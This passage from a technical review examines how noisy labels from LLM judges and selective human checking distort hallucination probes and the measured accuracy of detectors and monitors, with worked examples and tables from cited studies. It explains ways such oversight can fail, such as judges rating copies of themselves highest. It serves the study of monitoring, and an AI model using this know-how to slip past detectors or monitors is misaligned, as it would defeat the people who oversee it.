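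Chen and colleagues put the noise at 15% in every set. That can't be right for the judge labels, because they report the judge's accuracy on TRIVIA+ as 74.9%, which means about 25% of its labels are wrong.

They used the noisy labels to train detectors and to test judges. The second column below gives the F1 score of a Mistral-7B detector fine-tuned on each set and tested on clean labels. The last two columns give results for judges tested against each set, one with three worked examples in its prompt (few-shot) and one without.

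| Labels | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Few-shot judge, F1 | Plain judge, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.749 |
| Judge | 0.643 | 0.929 | – |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.724 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.664 |

Every kind of noise in the training labels lowered F1, but only by 0.02 to 0.03. The paper's results section reports no significant difference between random errors and errors that depend on the sample, and the F1 scores support this. The introduction, however, says that sample-dependent errors, as opposed to random ones, hurt detection significantly. Random flips lowered F1 the most, and the judge labels lowered it the least despite having the most errors.

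However, this is weak evidence that realistic errors are harmless. Even if the test set had included all 3,224 answers, accuracy would have had a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, and the real test set was smaller. Chen and colleagues also chose the fine-tuned detector's threshold to maximize F1 on the clean test labels, which a developer with only noisy labels could not do. Class-conditional noise mainly shifts the threshold, so tuning it on clean labels hides much of the noise's effect.

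Noise in the test labels had a much larger effect. The few-shot judge scored 0.929 against the judge labels and 0.692 against the clean ones. It is the plain judge with a slightly longer prompt, so the two make mostly the same mistakes, and those mistakes count as correct under the judge labels. The fine-tuned detector's F1 also rose on judge labels, to 0.708, even though its accuracy fell from 0.727 to 0.685. The judge marks nearly half of the answers as hallucinated, and F1 tends to rise with the share of positives.

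The plain judge's accuracy shows that human mistakes aren't random either. If 15% of the test labels are wrong and those errors are independent of the judge's, its measured accuracy should drop from 0.749 to 0.749 × 0.85 + 0.251 × 0.15 = 0.674. With random flips it dropped to 0.664, close to that figure. It was higher with dissenting-worker errors (0.724) and dissenting-label errors (0.707), so the annotators' mistakes must overlap with the judge's. These mistakes still make the judge look worse than it is, but by less than independent mistakes would. A developer who corrected the 0.724 as if the label errors were random would get (0.724 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.82, instead of 0.749.

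### Tests on detectors that read activations

HaluNet is a small network that combines a model's token probabilities with its activations. Tong and colleagues trained it on judge labels with plain cross-entropy, then flipped some training labels at random to test its tolerance. The test used Llama-3-8B's answers to SQuAD, a set of reading questions, without the passages that contain the answers:

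| Labels flipped | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.827 |
| 5% | 0.818 |
| 10% | 0.824 |
| 20% | 0.819 |
| 30% | 0.791 |

Performance is stable with up to 20% wrong labels and worse at 30%, where the three runs also varied more. The 0% figure comes from a single run, so the small drops up to 20% could be chance.

The theory predicts this stability, because uniform noise doesn't change the ideal ranking and mainly reduces the effective sample size. By the rough guide above, flipping 20% of the labels is like dividing the number of training examples by 2.8, and flipping 30% is like dividing it by 6.3. Tong and colleagues had about 130,000 examples, so they could lose most of them and still have enough.

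The test is little help in assessing the judge's own errors, because the flips were added to labels the judge had already assigned. Even at "0%", those labels could still contain the judge's mistakes. The main benchmark results also use judge labels for scoring, so a detector that learns to copy the judge's mistakes gets credit for them. The separate comparison with human labels, where HaluNet's AUROC was 0.874, is better evidence that the judge's errors did little harm. But this was a favorable case, with short answers and a judge that agreed with people 94% of the time, and it involved no robust loss.

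Srey and colleagues used a robust loss, but their main results don't include the same network trained with plain cross-entropy, so they don't show how much the loss helped. Even with it, their method did worse than training on real labels on the two harder datasets.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) gives each of Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD questions two labels, one from Mistral-7B acting as a judge and one from word matching and text similarity. It trains five kinds of probe on the judge's labels, and the best had an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 held-out answers. No person labeled those answers, so this figure measures how well the probe predicts the judge's labels.

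To allow for wrong labels, Salehmohamed and colleagues used label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.975 and 0.025. Smoothing guards against overconfidence but doesn't correct for the wrong labels. On average, it gives the same loss as flipping 2.5% of the labels at random. Natarajan's correction moves the targets the other way, to 1.5 and −0.17 for the example judge. Smoothing may still help by keeping the weights small, but the researchers don't report results without it.

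None of these studies reports, among its main results, a comparison in which only the loss changes. The closest evidence comes from ordinary text classification. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dawei Zhu and colleagues in which the language model BERT was robust to random label errors but not to errors made by automatic labeling rules. In that study, methods for handling label noise sometimes made BERT's results worse.

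TRIVIA+ would allow a direct test of noise-tolerant losses for hallucination detection. Someone could train the same probe on the judge's labels with plain cross-entropy, forward correction and generalized cross-entropy, set each threshold without clean labels, and score all three against the human verdicts. A fourth probe, trained on human labels randomly flipped at the judge's error rates, would show how much of the damage comes from which examples the judge mislabels rather than how often it errs.

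Until such results exist, a few human checks are probably more useful than a more elaborate loss. Some of these checks can cover outputs on which automatic labelers disagree. Salehmohamed and colleagues found that their two labels disagreed mostly on borderline answers, such as those close to the reference but not fully supported by the passage. Checking these would correct many errors, but it would miss every error that the labelers share. In the study by Jain and colleagues, for example, 14 judges unanimously accepted a quarter of the invalid items. Other checks therefore need to cover randomly chosen outputs on which every labeler agrees.

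## What the probe ends up detecting

Wrong labels have so far damaged detectors most when they clustered on one kind of output. For a linear probe, one can calculate the damage exactly, because the probe is a single direction in activation space and the labels determine that direction.

### Errors that depend only on the true class

Suppose that the activations of false outputs average μ_F and those of true outputs average μ_T. Suppose also that both classes vary around their averages in the same way, so that they share a covariance matrix Σ. Write δ for the difference μ_F − μ_T. The natural linear probe then has the weights

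w = Σ⁻¹δ

This direction is δ with less weight on directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes it directly from the averages and Σ. If both classes are normally distributed, it is the best possible direction, and logistic regression finds it too.

Now let the example judge supply the labels. Of the 2,200 outputs it labels "false", 800 are true, so the share of wrong members in that group is α = 0.36. Of the 7,800 it labels "true", 600 are false, so β = 0.08. (These are shares of each labeled group, whereas the judge's error rates of 0.30 and 0.10 are shares of each true class.) If its errors depend only on the true class, the 800 false alarms are a random sample of true outputs and average μ_T. The group averages are then

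labeled "false": (1 − α)μ_F + αμ_T

labeled "true": (1 − β)μ_T + βμ_F

and the difference between them is

(1 − α − β)δ = 0.56δ

The difference is shorter but points the same way. The wrong members also spread each labeled group out along δ, which changes the covariance to Σ + kδδᵀ, with k = 0.106 here. This can't turn the probe either, because the new weights are

w = 0.56/(1 + kD²) · Σ⁻¹δ

where D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, and D is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. With normally distributed classes and a D of 2, LDA gives:

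| | Verified labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Length of w, relative to verified labels | 1 | 0.39 |
| Hallucinations scoring above 0.5 | 62% | 37% |
| True outputs scoring above 0.5 | 4.5% | 1.0% |

Label errors that depend only on the true class preserve the probe's ranking of outputs but change its intercept and calibration. A developer who keeps the threshold at 0.5 therefore misses two fifths of the hallucinations the probe would otherwise have caught.

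The formula also applies to confirmed sets. Under SCAR, all 500 confirmed outputs are false, as are 1,500 of the 9,500 unconfirmed ones, so α is 0, β is 0.16 and the difference is 0.84δ.

### Errors that depend on the output

If the judge's errors depend on anything else about the output, the wrong members of each group are no longer random samples, and the difference gains extra terms. For the example judge it becomes

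0.56δ + 0.24·gap_F + 0.42·gap_T

Here gap_F is the average activation of hallucinations the judge flags minus the average activation of those it passes, and gap_T is the same difference among true outputs. Both gaps compare outputs with the same truth value, so they reflect only the other properties that lead the judge to flag an output, such as length, clumsy phrasing or an unfamiliar topic.

Suppose that half the outputs in each class are long, so length is unrelated to truth. The judge flags 90% of long hallucinations and 50% of short ones, and 18% of long true outputs and 2% of short ones. Overall, it still flags 70% of hallucinations and 10% of true outputs. If s is the average activation of long outputs minus that of short ones, the labeled difference is 0.56δ + 0.30s.

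If s and δ are at right angles and each two standard deviations long, a probe that uses the labeled difference as its weights points 28° away from δ, and its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.87. The probe does worst on short hallucinations, which it scores above long true outputs only 72% of the time, compared with 92% for a probe trained on verified labels. LDA accounts for the extra variation that length causes, but its direction is still off by 24°.

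Selective checking has the same effect. The earlier confirmed set has 450 blatant hallucinations and 50 subtle ones. Let b be the average activation of blatant hallucinations minus that of subtle ones. The difference in average activation between the confirmed and unconfirmed outputs is 0.84δ + 0.42b, so a probe trained without propensity weights shifts toward detecting blatancy.

A developer with some verified outputs can test for such a turn. If the judge's errors depend only on the true class, the probe should give the same average score to the true outputs that the judge flags and the true outputs that it passes, provided that the probe didn't train on them. In an audit of 400 outputs, the judge would flag about 32 of the 320 true ones. In the length example, these would score an average of 0.38 standard deviations higher than the true outputs that the judge passes, with a standard error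 of 0.19, so an audit of that size would only just detect the problem.

### Does the model fit real activations?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used three datasets that supply both factual and hallucinated answers, so the models read the answers instead of writing them. The average AUROCs were:

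| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ alone | 0.834 |
| LDA, with a covariance estimate suited to many dimensions | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |

LDA comes close to the best probe using only the class averages and a shared covariance, which is all the derivation assumes. A small neural network, which can use more complicated patterns, stayed within 0.002 of logistic regression on every combination of model and dataset. Statistical tests rejected a normal distribution for both classes every time, so the fit isn't exact.

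Lee and colleagues' most striking result is that the AUROC fell to 0.499 when they removed δ from the activations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would happen with any data. Removing δ gives the two classes the same average in the training set, so the best a linear probe can do is set all its weights to zero.

More worryingly, δ accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in activations. The rest comes from other factors, and even a weak correlation between one of them and the labels could add a sizable extra term.

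The paired design also limits how far the results apply. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the ready-made answers. When the researchers applied the δ from those answers to 817 examples built on the model's own answers, 370 of them hallucinated, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The δ from the model's own answers was nearly at right angles to the δ from the ready-made ones. Directions from different datasets were also nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of about 0.12.

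Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. Each δ could instead reflect the writing habits of whoever wrote that dataset. Length alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.610, and removing its influence changes the results by no more than 0.003. Lee and colleagues therefore rule it out as the main explanation, but answers can differ in style in many other ways.

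### Correct labels and the wrong feature

A probe trained on TruthfulQA can partly separate correct from incorrect answers by their wording alone. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, took the benchmark's 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. Without access to the questions, the classifier was 68.9% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.715. Word count contributed almost nothing, but removing the negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592. Correct answers to questions about misconceptions often begin with "No", and a check for length alone would miss this pattern.

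The problem is worse on other datasets. On HaluEval's question-answering set, the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973, mostly because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. This may help explain the near-perfect HaluEval scores mentioned earlier.

These labels aren't wrong. The trouble is that in such a dataset δ itself contains the surface features, so perfect labels still teach them to the probe. To find out how much this matters, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions on the same topics with the cues reversed. The false answers were longer, hedged and began with a negation, while the true ones were bare assertions. Another 131 questions had naturally written answers. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models. They trained each one on the full TruthfulQA and again on a cleaned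 version, from which they had removed the 314 pairs that most reinforced the cues. The table shows how often some of these classifiers picked the true answer, where chance is 0.5:

| Representation | Reversed cues, full training set | Reversed cues, cleaned set | Natural answers, full set | Natural answers, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six surface features only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |
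| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |

The Llama classifier ranked the false answer higher nearly three times out of four, so it relied on the cues more than on anything related to truth. Cleaning the training set raised its score to roughly chance. Training on a random subset of the same size left the score at 0.242, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement. Cleaning helped significantly for five of the nine models. Real answers seldom reverse every cue at once, so the test exaggerates the practical danger. But even on natural answers, no classifier trained on the full set scored above 0.68.

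### Negation and rewording

Negated statements can also help show whether a probe detects truth or something correlated with it. A probe could succeed on affirmative statements such as "Riga is in Latvia" by detecting whether the two names belong together, but that rule gives the wrong answer for "Riga is not in Latvia". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes failed on negations, and that Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probes may have learned features that only correlate with truth in the training data.

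In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only doing better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5), but the trend suggests that more capable models use a more consistent direction for truth.

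Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions, unlike the direction in the pilot by Lee and colleagues. The difference may come from the training statements, which covered six topics and included negations. A substitute for truth that worked for one topic or sentence form would often have failed on the others. A developer can apply the same idea by spreading verification across many kinds of output.

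Rewording causes a different problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in AUROC means that the true and false statements had become harder to separate (a smaller D in the derivation), not that an old probe had become outdated.

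With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes' AUROC started at 0.96 or higher on simple true-or-false statements and fell as the text became less probable under the model. Translation reduced it more than the change in probability would suggest. Negation did not lower the AUROC of newly trained probes, so the model did encode whether negated statements were true, and earlier probes failed because they were trained without such statements.

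The size of the decline is uncertain because the paper reports standardized slopes as steep as −1.76, and a standardized slope with a single predictor can't be below −1. Typos matter less for hallucination detection than these tests suggest, because a model's own output is usually text to which it assigns high probability. The translation results are more relevant to a detector that has to work in several languages.

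### When simple text features do as well

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared probes with baselines that don't use activations. They gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was small, so a developer who saw only its score would overestimate how much the activations added.

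The researchers also tried to find the step at which a wrong solution became unrecoverable, by restarting the model from various points and counting how often it still reached the right answer. Since these steps tend to come late, a simple rule is to pick the step a fixed fraction of the way through. With the smaller model, this rule came within two steps of the right place 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for the purpose averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. With the larger model, the rule scored 50.3%, while a different type of probe scored 42.9% at best.

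This is weaker evidence about detecting falsehood, because finding the fatal step is a different task. The labels were also noisy, because each came from only 8 or 16 restarts. The average of five probes did beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the activations probably contain some information about the step that a single probe doesn't recover.

The same study shows that a probe's ratings depend heavily on how it is trained. Some wrong solutions had become unrecoverable partway through, while others could still have succeeded on another attempt. With the larger model, the probe trained on final answers rated an unrecoverable solution as more likely to be correct than a recoverable one 76% of the time. A probe trained on the success rates of the restarts read the same activations but did so only 40% of the time. The two probes differed in more than their labels,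 so the labels may not fully explain the gap.

### False in fact, but not to the model

Even in a dataset with perfect labels and no surface cues, the labels can differ from what the model represents, which is all a probe can read. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no basis for representing it as either true or false. A model that has learned a misconception can also represent a false statement as true.

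Verified labels are therefore noisy labels for what the model represents. Suppose the model represents 600 of the 2,000 hallucinations as true because it learned them as facts, and has no support for 800 of the 8,000 true outputs, which were lucky guesses. A probe that read the model's representation perfectly would catch 70% of the hallucinations and flag 10% of the true outputs, the same rates as the example judge.

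To catch the other 600 hallucinations, the probe would need a proxy for truth. If misconceptions cluster in folk medicine, for instance, the probe can lower its training loss by scoring claims on that topic as more likely to be false. Even verified labels reward this, because the topic does predict falsehood in the training data. The proxy stops working when the topics change or the model becomes more accurate about medicine.

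Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", were about invented things and stood in for facts that a model can't know. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these statements as true or false, and transferred poorly between subjects. A three-class probe, which also learned from statements labeled as neither, made this mistake less often and transferred better. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which they would have to be under a single δ.

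A fabricated citation may resemble these invented cities more than it resembles a statement that contradicts facts the model has learned. If so, a detector trained on simple falsehoods could miss fabrications, so the confirmed set should include both. The comparison is limited because the statements all described simple relations between two things, and a model may represent a made-up name differently from a real name that was missing from its training data.

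The mismatch also affects how to interpret a score. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read what the model represents. Calibrating the scores on verified outputs makes 0.5 mean that half of the outputs with that score are false, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Which predictions have been tested

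The closest test of the derivation comes from research on steering vectors, which TSV also uses. A steering vector is usually the difference between two group averages, so wrong labels should affect it just as they affect the labeled difference above. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for six behaviors, including power-seeking, from 800 pairs of responses with and without the behavior.

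Swapping the labels in a random share of the pairs made the vector much shorter but barely changed its direction, as the formula predicts. Swapping 20% of the pairs makes α and β both 0.20, which leaves 0.6δ, and swapping 40% leaves 0.2δ. Steering weakened noticeably once more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped. Replacing some pairs with examples of another behavior instead turned the vector toward that behavior, as the extra terms predict.

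Replacing the ordinary averages with a robust estimate, which gives outlying examples less weight, restored much of the length the vector had lost after label swaps. But when the two behaviors were closely related, the robust estimate sometimes treated the good examples as outliers and turned the vector further in the wrong direction. Robust averaging is therefore unlikely to help much when a judge's mistakes resemble its correct labels.

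Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing label errors that depend on the type of output. They relabeled whole groups of statements as true, retrained linear probes on 21 models, and counted how many actually true statements the new probes stopped accepting. They also ran a version of the test with prompts instead of probes. Relabeling statements about invented things generally changed more verdicts than relabeling statements from well-known fiction, especially in the prompting tests. This fits the idea that the type of error matters as well as the number, but the study measured changed verdicts, not the angle of the probe.

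None of these experiments tests how unequal error rates affect a truthfulness probe's intercept and calibration, or whether a real judge's mistakes shift the probe's direction toward length, fluency or topic. The TRIVIA+ experiment suggested earlier could address the second question if another probe were trained on the unaltered human labels. The angle between that probe and the judge-trained one would measure the shift, and the probe scores of true answers that the judge wrongly flagged would help show its cause.

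## Measuring a detector and relying on it for oversight

Developers usually measure a detector on whatever outputs people have checked, and people mostly check what the detector flagged. The detector from earlier sections flags 80% of the 2,000 hallucinations in the stream and 10% of the 8,000 true outputs. That makes 2,400 flags, 1,600 of them on false outputs. The 7,600 unflagged outputs include the 400 hallucinations it missed. Suppose reviewers check every flagged output and 100 random unflagged ones:

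| | Checked | False | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | about 5 | about 95 |

Recall calculated from the checked outputs alone is 1,600/1,605, or 99.7%, which is too high and makes the detector look better than it is. The false-positive rate is also too high, at 800/895, or 89%, but this error makes the detector look worse. Only the precision of 67% is right, because it depends only on flagged outputs, all of which reviewers checked.

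### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors recommend biopsies mostly to men whose blood test for prostate cancer is above a threshold, so little is known about cancers in men below it. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. For each test result, it takes the share of verified patients who are sick and applies that share to everyone with that result.

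For the detector, this means weighting each checked output by one over its chance of being checked, so a flagged output counts once and an unflagged one counts 76 times. On average, the audit finds 5.3 missed hallucinations, which represent 400 after weighting and give the correct recall of 80%. A single audit's estimate can be far off because it depends on the few missed hallucinations it finds. The standard error of the 400 is about 170, so recall ranges from 74% to 87% within one standard error.

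*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those are ill. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those are ill. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 91% of those who are ill and is normal for 58% of those who are healthy. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy changes these estimates to 57% and 91%. In a real breast cancer study, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the Begg–Greenes method lowered the estimated share of cases detected from 97% to 86%.

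The correction assumes that only the detector's result influences which outputs get verified. Suppose the 100 unflagged outputs came from user complaints instead of a random draw, and 30 of them were false. The formula would put missed hallucinations at 2,280 and recall at 41%, which would be too low. If reviewers had picked outputs that looked easy to verify, the formula could as easily overestimate recall.

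When several recorded factors influence which outputs reviewers check, the same calculation works within each combination of those factors. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this for three screening tests. A developer whose reviewers respond to the detector, an LLM judge and user complaints would have eight combinations, and some might contain hardly any checked outputs.

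Small counts make the corrected estimates imprecise even when the assumption holds. In the scan example, finding one ill patient instead of two among the 40 raises the corrected figure from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10%, mostly those with high test results. The test's true AUROC was 0.75. The corrected estimates were right on average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people, all verified, would be about as imprecise.

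This matters more as models improve. If only 100 of 10,000 outputs are false, the same detector catches 80 and leaves 20 among 8,930 unflagged outputs. Auditors who check 100 of those will find no false outputs four times out of five, which gives a corrected recall of 100%. If they find one, the corrected recall is 47%, and finding more lowers it further, so no result is close to the true 80%.

Developers can improve on this by sampling more heavily from outputs that score just below the threshold, where missed hallucinations are probably more common, and recording the sampling rates. They still need to check some of the lowest-scoring outputs, because those include the detector's most confident misses.

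### Scoring a detector against a judge's labels

An LLM judge can label every output, which removes the problem of incomplete checking but adds the judge's errors. Suppose the example judge's errors are independent of the detector's within each true class. Measured against the judge's labels, the detector then appears to have a recall of 55% instead of 80%, a false-positive rate of 15% instead of 10%, and a precision of 50% instead of 67%.

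AUROC also falls, by an easily calculated amount. As before, α is the share of outputs labeled "false" that are actually true (0.36), and β is the share of outputs labeled "true" that are actually false (0.08). We write A for the true AUROC and pick one output from each labeled group.

- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right. The detector ranks the pair as the labels imply with probability A.
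- With probability αβ, both labels are wrong. The detector matches them only when it ranks the pair incorrectly, which has probability 1 − A.
- Otherwise the two outputs are both true or both false, and the ranking is a coin flip.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

For the example judge, 1 − α − β is 0.56, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to have 0.70. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives this relation and similar ones for recall, the false-positive rate and precision. Setting α to 0 and β to π turns the AUROC relation into the earlier formula for proxy AUC.

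If the relation holds, a developer can compare detectors on the judge's labels without knowing α or β, because the better detector still gets the higher score. The developer can also train on these labels without knowing α or β. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) prove that the same detector minimizes a symmetric loss on pairs of outputs, one from each labeled group, whether the labels are clean or corrupted. This holds even when the error rates are unequal, which would shift the threshold if the loss applied to single outputs.

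The proof requires hallucinations to have the same distribution of features in both labeled groups, and true outputs likewise. That fails when the judge and the detector find the same outputs difficult. Take the earlier judge whose errors cluster on subtle hallucinations and on true answers with unusual names. Three detectors would score as follows:

| Detector | AUROC on verified labels | AUROC on the judge's labels |
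|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the judge's labels | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Probe that ranks blatant hallucinations first, then subtle ones, then true answers with unusual names, then other true answers | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Copy of the judge | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Scoring against the judge's labels ranks the detectors in exactly the wrong order, with the copy of the judge first. The same effect was less extreme on TRIVIA+, where a judge scored far higher against a similar judge's labels than against human ones.

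By the formula, with α and β as above, even a perfect detector should score only 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.78 if its scores are unrelated to the judge's errors. A score clearly above 0.78 means they are related, as they are for all three detectors in the table. The second probe ranks every hallucination above every true output, but among true outputs it gives the highest scores to answers with unusual names. The judge often flags these answers wrongly, which accounts for most of the probe's excess over 0.78. A score below 0.78 doesn't rule out shared errors.

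In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) use a similar limit to test estimates of the best AUROC any detector could reach. The true value is unknown for real data, so they replace a known share of the labels with random ones and check whether the estimate stays within the range given by their formula. The formula applies to random replacement, and a real judge's errors may not follow that pattern.

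### Combining many judge labels with a few checks

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge's labels without assuming anything about its errors. It averages the judge's labels over all outputs, then corrects that average with a random sample that people have checked:

estimate of π = average judge label over the stream + average of (truth − judge label) over the checked outputs

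The judge labels 22% of the stream "false". In a random sample of 400, it would miss about 24 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 32 true outputs. The correction is (24 − 32)/400 = −0.02, which lowers the estimated share of false outputs from 0.22 to 0.20. The estimate would be just as accurate for the judge with clustered errors, because the checks measure the total error whatever its pattern. A worse judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

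The gain in precision can be small. Here, the standard error falls from 0.020 with the 400 checks alone to 0.019. A later version multiplies the judge's labels in both averages by a factor chosen to make the result as precise as possible. For this judge the best factor is about 0.54, which lowers the standard error to 0.016. The result is close to that of the earlier calculation, which weighted the shares of false outputs among those the judge flagged and passed. Together, the 400 checks and the judge's labels are as precise as about 590 checks alone. If the judge missed just 3% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged just 3% of true outputs, the combination would be as precise as about 2,000 checks.

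Recall requires two such estimates, one for the share of outputs that are both false and flagged by the detector, and one for π. The first is 0.12 using the judge's labels alone and, on average, 0.16 after correction with the 400 checks. Dividing 0.16 by π, which is 0.20, gives a recall of 80%. With the plain method, the standard error of this recall is about 0.06, which is worse than the 0.045 from ignoring the judge. Choosing the best factor lowers the error to 0.039, so a developer should use this tuned version, at least with a judge as unreliable as this one.

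All of this depends on a random sample. If reviewers choose which outputs to check, the correction measures the judge's errors only on those outputs. If the developer set and recorded each output's probability of being checked, weighting the checked outputs accordingly fixes this bias.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold that works for one stream can be a poor choice for another, because precision depends on π:

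precision = recall × π / [recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)]

For the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, precision is 67% when π is 0.20, 30% when it is 0.05 and 7% when it is 0.01. Keeping precision at 67% and recall at 80% after π falls to 0.05 would require a false-positive rate of about 2%. Raising the threshold would normally lower recall too, so the developer may have to accept more false alarms or more misses.

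This doesn't show up on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad examples, where the same detector would have a precision of 89%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by reporting miss rates and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on the mix of examples. It tests 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of misbehaving and acceptable responses, including cases of fabricated citations. Models that missed less misbehavior generally raised more false alarms, so either rate alone is a poor guide to which monitor is better.

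Some developers want a threshold with a guarantee. Conformal methods choose one from labeled calibration examples so that the error rate stays below a limit with a stated probability, whatever the distribution of scores. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, apply this idea to models that describe images:

1. Split each response into separate claims, and ask the same model whether each claim is true of the image. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes" relative to "No", so here a high score suggests truth.
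2. For each possible threshold, remove the claims below it from 400 labeled calibration responses. In each response, compute the share of the remaining claims that are false. If no claims remain, the system abstains, and the response counts as having no errors.
3. Average these shares and add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of responses and δ is the accepted chance of failure.
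4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the total is no more than the target.

With a target of 10%, δ = 0.1 and n = 400, the margin is 0.054, so at most 4.6% of the remaining claims in the calibration data can be false. The formal guarantee is 17%, looser than the target, because the method tries up to 20,000 thresholds and one could pass by luck.

To find out what wrong labels do to this, Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped some calibration labels at random. The test used LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, on photographs of everyday scenes:

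| Labels flipped | Threshold | False claims on test responses | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | Under 0.1% | 77% |

The share of false claims stayed below the target, but with 15% of the labels flipped, the system abstained on three quarters of the responses. The flipped labels account for most of these abstentions. Even if every remaining claim were true, 15% of them would be labeled "false", so the calibration average can fall to 4.6% only if the system abstains on about 69% of responses, each of which then contributes zero.

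Random label flips are safe here because true claims far outnumber false ones among the high scores, so the flips make the detector look worse than it is. Systematic errors can make it look better. If the labeler missed 75% of false claims and never rejected a true one, a calibration average of 4.6% would mean that nearly 19% of the remaining claims were false, which exceeds both the target and the formal guarantee. An LLM judge that tends to accept claims could make similar errors. The problem would be worse if the labeler believed the same falsehoods as the model, since those are the false claims with the highest scores.

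It is unclear how much this affects the published results. The labels treated as true in the noise test came from GPT-4o, though earlier researchers had found that they agreed well with human ratings. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for the study's other two tasks, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 372. The 14% disagreement rate is close to the highest noise level in the table, but it could make the threshold too strict or too lenient, depending on which claims the labeler gets wrong.

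The guarantee also assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration ones, so a new version of the model requires recalibration. Calibration examples taken from a complaint queue don't meet this assumption. Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies to the average over all responses, so legal answers could exceed it while easier topics stay well below.

### When the detector decides what gets checked

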